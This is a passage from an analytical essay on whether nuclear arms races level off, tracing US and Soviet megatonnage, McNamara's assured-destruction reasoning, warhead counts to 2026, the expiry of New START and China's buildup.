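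Most of that drop came from retiring one type of bomb, the Mk-36. According to *Declassified Documents and the B-53 Bunker Buster* (2013), it held about 40 per cent of the stockpile's explosive power in the late 1950s, or roughly 8,000 of the 9,500 megatons that disappeared. Defence planners had come to want more bombs of about one megaton, because a bomber could carry several, drop them from low altitude and strike targets more selectively. President Eisenhower and his defense secretary, Thomas Gates, approved the Mk-36's retirement, so the decision came before the Kennedy administration and its calculations.

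American planners had not given up large bombs altogether, and total American megatonnage rose again by 55 per cent between 1961 and 1964 as new ones came into service. It then fell every year until 1974. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) notes that the Soviet total stayed considerably higher than the American one in the later part of the Cold War. Of the two rivals, only the United States clearly stopped adding megatons in the 1960s.

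### Why bigger bombs pay less

A blast wave spreads in every direction, so its energy has to fill a volume. The distance at which it can still knock down a given kind of building therefore grows with the cube root of the yield. The area within that distance grows with the square of the distance, and so with the yield to the power 2/3. Multiplying the yield by eight doubles the distance and quadruples the area.

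Wohlstetter illustrated this with the Hiroshima bomb, which had about 1,000 times the yield of one of the largest conventional bombs of the Second World War but would do structural damage to only about 100 times the area. Ninety per cent of its extra energy went into destroying nearby buildings more thoroughly than necessary. Analysts in the 1940s called this "overhitting" or "overkilling", long before "overkill" came to mean having too many weapons.

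To compare arsenals, analysts used equivalent megatons. They raised each weapon's yield in megatons to the power 2/3 and added up the results. One 8-megaton bomb counts as 4 equivalent megatons, because 8 to the power 2/3 is 4. Eight 1-megaton bombs count as 8, although both loads release the same energy.

Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985) estimate that a 100-kiloton warhead would destroy about 50 square kilometres by blast and fire. Scaling that area up by the same rule gives these figures:

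| Yield of one weapon (megatons) | Equivalent megatons | Area destroyed (sq km) | Area per megaton (sq km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 50 | 500 |
| 1 | 1 | 230 | 230 |
| 8 | 4 | 930 | 116 |
| 25 | 8.5 | 1,980 | 79 |
| 50 | 13.6 | 3,150 | 63 |

(Fire spreads somewhat further with rising yield than blast does, so the rule is a little unfair to the largest bombs.)

A very large bomb can also destroy a wider area than the city it targets. Moscow covered about 880 square kilometres in the 1960s, so one 8-megaton bomb could have destroyed nearly all of it. Much of the additional area destroyed by a 50-megaton bomb would have been fields and forest, and most Soviet cities were far smaller than Moscow. Planners could have attacked 50 cities with the same total yield divided among 50 one-megaton warheads.

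### Accuracy and air defences

Early weapons needed a large destructive radius partly because they missed by so much. A warhead destroys a small, strong target such as a missile silo only if the silo is within that radius. Since the radius grows with the cube root of the yield, the yield needed grows with the cube of the miss distance. If a weapon that typically misses by a mile needs 25 megatons, one that misses by half a mile needs about 3 megatons and one that misses by a quarter of a mile needs about 0.4.

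Greater accuracy reduced the need for yield mainly because American planners were aiming at Soviet forces, since missing by a mile hardly matters when the target is a big city. The Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues* attributes the 75 per cent drop in American megatonnage between 1960 and 1983 more to military considerations, including better accuracy, than to arms control.

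Accuracy explains only part of the decline. Wohlstetter argued that much of it was a response to Soviet air defences. Bombers carrying heavy bombs had to fly over their targets, and by the late 1950s they were less and less likely to reach them. The United States moved its weapons to missiles launched from aircraft, silos and submarines, but these missiles could not carry the largest bombs. Wohlstetter thought the main effect of fusion was to make weapons of low and medium yield smaller, lighter and cheaper, which let them fit on the missiles. The United States gave up yield for a better chance of reaching the target, much as fighter designers gave up speed for stealth.

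### How much damage was enough

McNamara at first told his planners to aim at Soviet forces and to spare cities at the start of a war. This "no cities" policy, which he announced in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in June 1962, gave him no obvious place to stop buying weapons, because every new Soviet missile was another target. According to *In the Shadow of MAD* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2001), William Kaufmann, one of his closest aides, recalled that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, then asked for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles. Kaufmann also recalled that McNamara kept asking him what the ceiling was.

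Targeting cities limited how many warheads planners needed. Leitenberg (2026) points out that large cities are few and cannot move, so it is not hard to calculate how many warheads would destroy them if none were shot down. In December 1963 McNamara began to favour a standard called assured destruction, which he made public in February 1965. It required the United States to be able to absorb a surprise Soviet attack and then kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry.

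Enthoven's "flat-of-the-curve" argument came from this work. He and K. Wayne Smith, who worked in the same Pentagon office, explained the reasoning in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, they called the percentages a "judgment" by McNamara that the president and Congress had accepted. Their table estimates what American warheads of one megaton, or the equivalent, would do to the Soviet Union if they reached their targets. The last column shows how many more people would die for each warhead added since the row above.

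| Warheads delivered | Deaths (millions) | Share of population killed | Share of industry destroyed | Deaths per extra warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15% | 59% | 370,000 |
| 200 | 52 | 21% | 72% | 150,000 |
| 400 | 74 | 30% | 76% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 96 | 39% | 77% | 55,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 44% | 77% | 33,000 |
| 1,600 | 116 | 47% | 77% | 18,000 |

Damage to industry levels off at about 400 warheads, and another 1,200 would add only one percentage point, because Soviet factories stood mostly in the larger cities, which would already have been destroyed. Doubling the attack from 400 warheads to 800 would still raise deaths from 74 million to 96 million. Each additional warhead would kill fewer people than the one before, but the deaths in the table never level off, so someone had to decide that the lower figure would deter the Soviet leaders about as well as the higher one.

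The standard required fewer than 400 delivered warheads. By interpolation, about 180 would kill 20 per cent of the Soviet population, about 290 would kill 25 per cent, and fewer than 100 would destroy half of Soviet industry. McNamara nevertheless used 400 in public, saying in September 1967 that 400 one-megaton weapons would kill more than a third of the Soviet population and destroy half its industry.

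### What the calculation did to the size of the force

Enthoven and Smith wrote that the United States had stopped at 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 41 Polaris submarines and about 500 bombers mainly because more would not have been worth the cost. If they were right, the stopping rule limited the largest weapons programme of the age.

Kaufmann, by contrast, called assured destruction "a device to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily" and "a white lie" in 1996. He said McNamara wanted to limit the budget and needed a standard to justify the limit. The dates fit his account better, because the Kennedy administration had settled most of its missile programme before McNamara changed his mind in December 1963, and the planned number of Minuteman missiles had already begun to fall from an early figure of 2,000.

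The size of the force is also hard to derive from the standard. In his 1967 speech McNamara said more than 2,200 weapons were on alert, more than five times the 400 he said would be sufficient, with an average yield of over a megaton. He had changed his public doctrine but never changed the war plan to match. Under the plan adopted in 1962, only 18 per cent of the weapons were aimed at cities and industry, and most of the rest at Soviet forces, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

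Planners bought more weapons than their targets required, partly so that enough would survive an attack and get through. In 1957 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, thought 232 warheads could destroy the Soviet Union. Fewer than 15 Polaris submarines could have carried them, but he wanted 45, with 720 missiles, so that enough would survive (Brookings' *How Much Was Enough?*). McNamara's staff went further and wanted bombers, land-based missiles and submarines each to be able to deliver 400 equivalent megatons alone. The size of even a force meant only for cities therefore depended on what the rival built. The number of targets stayed fixed, but the number of weapons needed to reach them rose as Soviet missiles became better at destroying American ones on the ground.

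The calculation was more useful for refusing requests than for setting a requirement. McNamara could use it to show Congress and the Air Force how little another thousand missiles would add, and his ceiling held. The United States stopped at 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles in 1967, five years before any agreement limited launchers. It did not build more in reply when the Soviet Union reached 1,440 by 1970, well above the 400 to 700 the CIA had predicted in the mid-1960s. This is good evidence of sufficiency in launchers but not in warheads, because the Pentagon was already developing MIRVs, which put several warheads on each missile.

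Counting only cities had also oversimplified the question. Wohlstetter thought assured destruction was at most an accounting device, and a bad guide to what the weapons were for. In 1974 he answered a proposal by Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, to keep the missiles but cap each warhead at 12.5 kilotons. Wohlstetter counted 6,200 such warheads, with a total yield of about 78 megatons, less than 1 per cent of the American stockpile that year. Yet he calculated that if three-quarters of the land-based missiles and fewer than half of the submarine missiles reached Soviet cities, they would promptly kill nearly 100 million people. A fall in megatonnage is therefore a poor measure of how many people an arsenal could kill.

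### Wohlstetter against the treadmill

By the early 1970s many American arms controllers believed that the United States and the Soviet Union were in an accelerating race, in which American planners exaggerated what the Soviet Union would build, the United States armed against the exaggeration, and the Soviet Union responded. Wohlstetter attacked this belief in the journal *Foreign Policy* in 1974 and extended the argument in 1976. Between 1962 and 1969 defense secretaries had repeatedly predicted how many missile silos the Soviet Union would add. He found that, excluding silos already under construction, the predictions averaged about a third of what the Soviet Union went on to build, and they got worse over time.

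He then looked at what the United States had been doing.

| American measure | Peak | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic budget, in 1976 dollars | $32.6 billion (1952) | $7.7 billion (1976) |
| Total explosive power of strategic weapons | 1960 | about 40% of the peak (1972) |
| Equivalent megatons of strategic weapons | 1960 | just over half the peak (1972) |
| Strategic warheads, including those for defence | 1964 | about 77% of the peak (1972) |
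| Air-defence aircraft and missiles | over 8,000 (1959) | less than a seventh of the peak (1972) |

The official figures released two decades later support his main point about explosive power. They show a total stockpile of 8,532 megatons in 1972, 42 per cent of the 1960 level and lower than in 1956.

Paul Warnke, a lawyer who had been a senior Pentagon official under Lyndon Johnson, replied to Wohlstetter in the spring of 1975. "Apes on a Treadmill" compared the superpowers to two apes jogging side by side and getting nowhere. Warnke wanted the United States to go first in holding back some new weapons and to invite the Soviet Union to do the same. He accepted that some of Wohlstetter's facts damaged the metaphor of a race, but he still wrote of America's tendency "to spend these steadily increasing billions". Wohlstetter answered that the two countries were moving in opposite directions,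 and that Warnke had overlooked the falling budgets described in Wohlstetter's article.

Wohlstetter was right about spending. The strategic budget fell even before adjusting for inflation, from $12.1 billion in 1961 to $7.7 billion in 1976. Even if critics added a share of the Pentagon's general overhead, the 1962 figure was still nearly double that of 1976.

Wohlstetter's budget figures are weaker evidence of saturation than they look, because much of the decline came from replacing expensive weapons with cheaper ones. In 1956 the Air Force was running nearly 1,500 medium bombers of a single type, along with about 850 tanker aircraft and a network of overseas bases. Missiles cost far less to keep ready. Spending also fell because the country had largely given up trying to stop Soviet bombers. Wohlstetter did not claim that the United States had stopped competing. He thought its forces were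 better in 1976 than in the mid-1950s because they were safer from attack and easier to control. He welcomed new technology, much as Huntington had, as the way to get more from less.

Explosive power is the part of Wohlstetter's case that fits saturation best. The US total fell while the Soviet Union was hostile and building quickly, and it had been falling for years before the two governments signed their first agreement on strategic arms in 1972. Between about 1959 and 1972, Wohlstetter reported, the number of offensive strategic warheads rose by roughly half while their average yield fell to less than a quarter. Together, these changes cut total yield by two-thirds but equivalent megatons by only about 45 per cent, and the weapons were also becoming more accurate.

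Warnke's treadmill describes this qualitative competition fairly well, though he was wrong about its price. Both countries kept replacing their missiles, and neither gained a lasting advantage. The metaphor also implies that if one side holds back, the other will too, and that prediction did badly. The United States stopped adding launchers in 1967, but the Soviet Union kept building and overtook it. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, told Congress in 1979 that "when we cut, they build". Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, cites the remark as evidence against the whole idea that restraint is returned. This was not a clean test, though, because a Soviet planner would hardly have seen restraint in an opponent with more warheads and better aim, however many megatons it had scrapped.

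Whether the US–Soviet rivalry was an arms race depends on the measure used. Jennings (1974), in *The US/Soviet Arms Competition*, tested the rivalry against Huntington's definition by requiring annual increases of 5 per cent for at least three years, matched by the other side. He found an intense race between 1949 and 1953 and a moderate one from 1961 to 1968, and thought the competition had since become more qualitative. American megatonnage was mostly declining during the moderate race. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, thought that there was a race but that the United States had "chosen only to jog" while the Soviet Union ran. In his view, Soviet programmes followed five-year plans and the military's own doctrine far more than they responded to any particular American weapon. If he was right, the American decision that it had enough explosive power could not have slowed them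 much.

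## Strategic warhead counts from 1967 to 2026

The United States stopped adding missile launchers in 1967 but kept adding warheads to its missiles for another twenty years. Its total warhead count still peaked in 1967, at 31,255, because it was retiring many short-range and defensive warheads. The Soviet total peaked about twenty years later at over 40,000. Both have since fallen by almost 90 per cent.

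Treaties, the end of the Cold War and the failure of the Soviet economy all contributed to that fall, and their effects were hard to separate while a treaty was in force. On 5 February 2026 the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired. If the two countries already had as many warheads as they wanted, the numbers should stay where they are.

### Three ways to count an arsenal

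The total stockpile includes every usable warhead a country owns, from city-destroying bombs to artillery shells and depth charges. Strategic warheads are those on weapons with enough range to reach the rival's homeland. Launchers are the silos, vehicles, submarine tubes and bombers from which a country would send strategic warheads. Most arms treaties have limited launchers, some have limited the strategic warheads deployed on them, and none has limited the total stockpile.

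The American Minuteman III missile shows how much the measures can differ. Loaded with the three warheads it can carry, it counts as one launcher and three strategic warheads. The United States now keeps only one on each missile. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate that 600 warheads of one type are available for 200 of these missiles, with 200 on the missiles and 400 in storage. The United States could therefore triple the number of warheads deployed on those missiles without building any new warheads or silos.

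The American totals below are official up to 2017. The Soviet and Russian ones are outside estimates, and some put the Soviet peak as high as 45,000. Neither column includes retired warheads waiting to be taken apart.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,600 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 8,300 |
| 1971 | 25,830 | 13,000 |
| 1974 | 28,537 | 17,000 |
| 1978 | 24,418 | 25,000 |
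| 1986 | 23,317 | 40,000 |
| 1990 | 21,392 | 33,000 |
| 2000 | 10,577 | 12,000 |
| 2017 | 3,822 | 4,300 |
| 2026 | 3,700 | 4,400 |

### What the United States retired after 1967

The American total fell by more than 5,400 warheads between 1967 and 1971, before the United States and the Soviet Union had signed any agreement on strategic arms. Most of the retired weapons were never meant for use against the Soviet homeland. By 1974, the Army and Air Force had closed their BOMARC sites and most of their Nike Hercules sites in the United States. Both were anti-aircraft missiles that could carry nuclear warheads to destroy bomber formations. The Air Force also retired a nuclear version of the Falcon, a missile that interceptors carried. The Army retired the Davy Crockett, a gun that fired a 76-pound nuclear projectile up to two and a half miles.

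Air defence had lost much of its purpose once the Soviet Union could attack with missiles. The Davy Crockett was hard to control in battle and put nuclear weapons in the hands of small infantry units. There was no shortage of money or material behind these decisions. The United States had already stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964, because it had enough. (President Johnson and Khrushchev announced cuts in production at about the same time, so that step was partly a tacit understanding.)

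This is fairly good evidence of saturation in short-range and defensive weapons, because the United States was still in a hostile rivalry, could have kept the warheads and was under no obligation to give them up. But only the American side made these cuts. The Soviet total increased almost fivefold between 1967 and 1986, and had passed the American total by about 1978. The American total also rose again by 2,700 between 1971 and 1974, as the United States added new warheads for long-range missiles faster than it retired old weapons.

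### MIRV and the agreements that capped launchers

The new warheads were for MIRVs. A MIRV missile carries a small manoeuvring stage that releases its warheads one at a time on slightly different courses, so that each can hit its own target. The United States deployed its first MIRVs on Minuteman III in 1970 and on the Poseidon submarine missile in 1971. American planners wanted them partly to get past a missile defence that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. McNamara could also cite them as a reason to refuse Air Force requests for more missiles.

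| American missiles | Launchers, 1967 | Warheads, 1967 | Launchers, 1978 | Warheads, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based, one warhead | 1,054 | 1,054 | 504 | 504 |
| Minuteman III, three warheads | – | – | 550 | 1,650 |
| Polaris | 656 | 656 | 160 | 160 |
| Poseidon, about ten warheads | – | – | 496 | 4,960 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | 1,710 | 7,274 |

(Some Polaris missiles carried three warheads, but all three fell around the same target, so the table counts them as one.)

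The number of missile launchers did not change, while the number of targets they could attack more than quadrupled. McNamara had refused more launchers because another missile was not worth its price. MIRV made each warhead cheaper because several could now share a missile, silo and crew. By the same reasoning, buying thousands more warheads then made sense. A measure that has levelled off because of cost can start growing again when a new technology makes the next unit cheaper.

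The first agreement, reached in May 1972 at the end of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), froze missile launchers for five years at roughly the numbers each side already had or was building. The United States could have 1,054 silos and up to 710 submarine tubes, and the Soviet Union about 1,600 silos and 950 tubes. The freeze confirmed a level the United States had chosen in 1967. The agreement did not limit warheads, and the Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated it, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully.

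A second agreement, SALT II, followed in 1979. It capped each side's launchers at 2,400, later falling to 2,250, and limited how many could carry MIRVs and how many warheads each type of missile could have. The US Senate never approved it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, though both governments largely kept to it until 1986. The limits were loose enough that the Soviet Union could keep its 308 largest missiles, which alone carried ten warheads each, or about three for every Minuteman silo.

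MIRV also made it more tempting to strike first. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and a warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. With one warhead per missile, an attacker firing all its missiles destroys about 800 and has none left, while the victim still has 200. With three warheads per missile, the attacker can send two at each silo by firing only 667 missiles. This destroys about 960 of the victim's missiles, leaving it 40 with 120 warheads, while the attacker still has 333 with about 1,000. Submarines at sea would escape such an attack, so neither superpower could have carried one out safely, but each had a reason to worry about its silos and to aim at the other's.

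### Whether secure retaliation ends a race

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that these worries made little sense. Neither superpower could prevent the other from destroying it, even by attacking first. A bigger arsenal would not protect a country or win it a war, so relative strength no longer mattered as it had when armies could conquer each other. Each side could ignore what the other added. In Richardson's equations, the reaction terms k and l would drop to zero, and each arsenal would settle at a level that depended only on its own country's grievance and fatigue.

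Part of the record fits saturation, since the United States did not build to catch up when the Soviet Union overtook it in land-based missiles and later in total warheads.

Improvements in weapon quality are hard to reconcile with the saturation explanation. In the late 1970s the United States improved the guidance of Minuteman III. In 1986 it deployed the MX, a very accurate missile with ten warheads, and in 1990 the Trident II, the first submarine missile accurate enough to threaten hardened silos. Soviet designers also improved the accuracy of their largest missiles, and both navies spent heavily on finding each other's submarines. All of these efforts served counterforce, the ability to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before it can use them, which should have been useless if retaliation was certain.

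Jervis's *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) had already criticised American planners for treating nuclear weapons like ordinary ones. His theory did poorly as a forecast, but because he knew what governments were doing, it can survive as advice about what states ought to do.

His critics deny that the planners were confused. Brendan Green argues in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) that American leaders were never sure that mutual vulnerability would last, or that allies and Soviet leaders would be indifferent to the balance. The United States was better at technology than at producing missiles in bulk. On Green's account, it could compete by using SALT's launcher limits to hold down numbers, where the Soviet Union was gaining, and putting its effort into quality, where it had the advantage.

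In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate that an American land-based missile warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo rose from about 54 per cent in 1985 to about 74 per cent in 2017, while a submarine-launched warhead's chance rose from 9 per cent to about 80 per cent. They argue that better sensors are also making mobile missiles and submarines easier to find. If a country can lose its ability to retaliate, it has good reason to keep adding and improving weapons.

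Their silo figures are persuasive, but silos are the easiest targets because they do not move. A single surviving Russian *Borei*-class submarine, which carries 16 missiles with up to six warheads each, could still launch as many as 96 warheads at American cities. A leader would have to be nearly certain of finding every submarine and mobile missile, and no calculation of silo kills gives that certainty. Jervis seems right about what an attack could achieve, but his critics seem right about how governments behave. This is a problem for any theory of self-limiting competition, because governments can keep buying weapons after the value of another one has become very small.

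### Why the totals fell after 1986

The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986, counting retired ones, and about 12,187 at the start of 2026. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda et al., 2025) notes that most of the drop happened in the 1990s, though officials often credit it to arms control.

| Period | Fall in the US stockpile | Share of the fall, 1987–2026 | Main event |
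|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–90 | 2,183 | 11% | INF Treaty |
| 1990–93 | 9,881 | 50% | end of the Cold War |
| 1993–2003 | 1,484 | 7% | START limits take effect |
| 2003–07 | 4,318 | 22% | cut ordered by George W. Bush |
| 2007–26 | 2,009 | 10% | New START |

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991. It was the first agreement to abolish a class of nuclear weapon, but those missiles were a small part of either arsenal.

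Half of the American decline came in three years. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missiles and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships. Gorbachev responded with similar steps eight days later. No treaty required these cuts, although the exchange came close to a tacit agreement. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance in eastern Europe, had dissolved that July. Its armies were going home, so the shells kept in West Germany to stop them no longer had targets. Because the conflict itself had largely ended, these cuts are not an example of saturation.

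The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in July 1991, but it did not take effect until December 1994. It limited each side to 1,600 launchers and 6,000 warheads. The United States cut its deployed strategic warheads by 44 per cent, from 10,563 in 1990 to 5,949 in 2001, under the treaty's counting rules. Its total stockpile barely changed for most of that period because it stored many of the warheads it removed from missiles. The next big cut to the stockpile, under George W. Bush, went far beyond what his 2002 treaty with Russia required, since that treaty limited only deployed warheads.

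Economic exhaustion probably mattered more on the Soviet side. The CIA estimated that defence took around 15 per cent of Soviet output in the 1980s, more than twice the American share. But the Soviet economy had been slowing since the mid-1970s, and the stockpile still roughly doubled between 1975 and 1986, so poverty alone cannot explain why the buildup stopped when it did. Gorbachev's decision to end the confrontation fits the timing better. Poverty then helps explain why Russia did not rebuild, since Russian warheads had shorter working lives than American ones and the stockpile would shrink unless the government kept paying to remake them.

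Arms control mainly affected strategic weapons, making the reductions predictable and allowing inspectors to check them. The total would probably have fallen steeply after 1989 anyway.

### What New START held down

New START, the treaty that expired in February, was the eighth agreement of its kind since 1972, according to Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*. It came into force in 2011 and gave each side until 2018 to get down to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers. (It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.)

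| Date | US launchers | US warheads | Russian launchers | Russian warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 882 | 1,800 | 521 | 1,537 |
| September 2022 | 659 | 1,420 | 540 | 1,549 |
| Limit | 700 | 1,550 | 700 | 1,550 |

Russia was already below both limits when the treaty came into force, so the treaty did not cause its earlier reductions. But in 2016 Russia declared nearly 1,800 deployed warheads, as new missiles with several warheads each entered service, and it had to reduce the number before the 2018 deadline. At the last exchange of figures, in September 2022, it was one warhead and 160 launchers below the limits.

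The treaty was therefore limiting Russia's warheads, while money and industry were limiting its launchers. The American position in 2022 looks more like sufficiency, since the United States was 130 warheads and 41 launchers below the treaty's limits and had almost 2,000 more warheads in storage.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 over American support for Ukraine and stopped sharing data, and the United States then stopped sharing its own. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for a year after it expired. Donald Trump said the next month that this sounded "like a good idea", but in January 2026 he said that if the treaty expired, it expired, according to NTI, a nuclear-security organisation in Washington.

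On 5 February Axios reported overnight talks about continuing to observe the limits. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, cite a State Department official who rejected the offer and called New START a "bad deal", but Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, writes that Washington never formally answered. By August the United States and Russia had no arms control dialogue, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Moscow daily Коммерсантъ.

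### Ten months without a limit

These are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026, a month before the treaty expired.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | 1,796 | 34 |
| Stored warheads | 1,930 | 2,604 | 586 |
| Total stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Change in stockpile since January 2025 | 0 | +91 | +20 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | 1,020 | – |

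The deployed figures are higher than a count under the treaty's rules would be, because they include weapons stored at bomber bases and, for the United States, about 100 short-range bombs in Europe. Most of Russia's increase comes from analysts revising their estimates after US Strategic Command published its own figure of about 4,600. The analysts estimate that Russian missiles alone carry about 1,596 warheads, slightly above the old limit of 1,550, but judge that Russia has probably stayed within it. Such estimates are clearly too imprecise to detect a small violation.

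Both countries could quickly deploy many more warheads by "uploading", or moving warheads from storage onto existing missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes what each could do.

| | Possible additional warheads | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| US bombers | up to 800 available | days or weeks |
| US submarines | 800–900 in theory, 400–500 in practice | many months |
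| US land-based missiles | about 400 | years |
| Russian bombers | hundreds | days or weeks |
| Russian submarines | 200–300 | months |
| Russian land-based missiles | about 400 | years |

Adding warheads to American submarine missiles brings diminishing returns. Each missile now carries four or five warheads and could carry eight. But a crew would then have to fire a missile carrying eight warheads to strike one or two targets, so planners would probably stop about halfway. For Russia, Kristensen and colleagues repeat an estimate that uploading could increase deployed warheads by up to 60 per cent, but the roughly 810 strategic warheads they now count in Russian storage would add only about 45 per cent.

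So far neither country appears to have uploaded warheads on any scale. Kristensen and Korda report no American uploading in 2025, and the Russian government has said it will keep to the limits for now. In late November, Lewis still described American uploading as a future possibility. Before New START expired, Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated it for the United States, warned senators of a "rapid upload campaign" by Russia, according to TWZ, a defence news site, but there has been no public sign of one.

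Ten months is a short trial, too short to expect extra warheads on land-based missiles. Loading bombers takes only days, however, and neither side seems to have done it, which suggests that neither urgently wanted more deployed weapons. Each side may also have been avoiding the risk of accidents and attacks at bomber bases, or trying not to provoke the other. Putin has promised to observe the limits only as long as Washington does, and his offer runs out in February 2027. The two countries could therefore be observing a tacit agreement.

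Neither the United States nor Russia can build launchers quickly, even if it wants to. The new American land-based missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost. The first of the new American missile submarines is 17 months behind schedule. Russia's Sarmat heavy missile is more than eight years late, and its flight test in May 2026 was its first known success in four years.

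Some American decisions could increase the counts. Congress has provided $62 million towards reopening submarine tubes that the United States closed to comply with New START, four on each of its 14 boats. If it reopened all 56 and refilled 50 empty silos, the United States could have about 765 deployed launchers, well above the treaty's old limit. It is also developing a nuclear cruise missile for ships and submarines, although the first President Bush promised in 1992 not to do so. Kristensen and Korda think that weapon could bring the first significant rise in the American stockpile since 1996.

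The INF Treaty ended earlier, and what has happened since is less encouraging. The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of building a banned cruise missile. Russia has since fired that missile, conventionally armed, at Ukraine. It has also used the Oreshnik and deployed it in Belarus. The Oreshnik is a new missile that has a range the treaty banned and can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Demand for such missiles survived the treaty's 32-year ban. Battleships likewise grew again when the naval treaties lapsed.

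### China leaves its plateau

For decades China was the best example of a nuclear power that had decided it had enough. It said it needed only the minimum force to deter an attack, and as late as 2020 the Pentagon put its stockpile in the low 200s, while the United States and Russia had about 4,000 warheads each. China had known how to build MIRVs since the early 1980s but did not deploy any until 2014. Its arsenal had saturated by every test applied to the earlier cases, since it could have built more, had powerful rivals and had signed no treaty limiting its numbers.

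China's stockpile then began to grow. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. China has built three fields of missile silos, and the Pentagon says it has loaded more than 100 of the silos. Kristensen and Korda count about 475 Chinese launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, compared with 400 American and 324 Russian ones. Most of China's warheads remain in storage, away from the missiles.

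It is uncertain how fast China's arsenal will grow. The stockpile rose by only about 20 warheads in 2025, and reaching 1,000 by January 2030 would take about 95 a year. The Pentagon has described production as slower than before. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 warheads only by assuming that China has already made up to 160 for its new silos. China has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads but would have to produce more of these materials to go far beyond that.

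American forecasts of Chinese warhead growth have been too high before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, about twice the actual number. The Pentagon has dropped its projection of 1,500 by 2035 from its latest reports. American forecasts of Soviet missile building in the 1960s were too low, so past errors don't show whether current forecasts should be adjusted up or down.

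China's reason for changing its mind affects whether its arsenal will level off. One explanation is that the old force was no longer safe. A country with 200 warheads can retaliate only if enough of them survive, and American missiles had become much more accurate while American missile defences had improved. China's new silos, launch-detection satellites and longer-range submarine missiles would all help its forces survive or launch in time. If that is the motive, the growth should stop once China feels sure of retaliating, though at a higher level than it used to consider enough.

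Tong Zhao, an expert on China's nuclear policy, gives a more political explanation. In Semafor's summary of his argument, Chinese leaders believed that apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness, and they wanted to undermine American confidence in its dominance. An arsenal meant to change how a rival behaves has no obvious stopping point, because how much is enough depends on the rival's reaction. Zhao also notes that many Chinese officials and experts do not know their government's nuclear strategy, which makes it hard for outsiders to choose between the two explanations.

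China's buildup could lead the United States to deploy more warheads, whatever China's purpose. Each new Chinese silo is another target for American planners, as each Soviet one was in the 1960s. Kristensen and Korda count about 320 silo launchers for one type of Chinese missile. Assigning two warheads to each would take 640, more than a third of the strategic warheads the United States has deployed. Lewis expects the United States to respond to that pressure first by putting more warheads on existing missiles and then by adding launchers, and expects Russia to add weapons in turn.

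China rejects limits on its arsenal while the American and Russian ones are so much larger. On 19 November, in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no numbers. Lewis proposes that each country promise to stay at or below 700 deployed launchers, New START's old limit. He counts 659 for the United States, 540 for Russia and about 492 for China, or about 642 if China fills every silo. The promise would be easy to make because all three are below the limit and none would have to give up any launchers. Satellites could check the numbers without inspectors. As Lewis acknowledges, the promise would not limit warheads, and all three countries already have missiles that can carry several.

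## How often past arms races ended by fading out

Fighter speed, bomb yield and China's old nuclear arsenal are well known partly because they levelled off, so we cannot use them to estimate how often arms races end that way. For that we need a list compiled for another purpose. In 1958 Huntington listed thirteen arms races to study when they lead to war, from the Anglo-French naval race of 1840 to the nuclear race that began in 1946.

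One in three of the races on that list that had finished by 1987 faded out, and hardly any of those stopped because of saturation. Single measures of military strength have saturated more often than whole races, but the rivals then usually went on competing over something else.

### Huntington's thirteen races

Huntington described the endings of many of the races but did not sort them all by outcome. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987, its editor sorted them in a table, citing the judgement of Charles Fairbanks of Johns Hopkins University and others.

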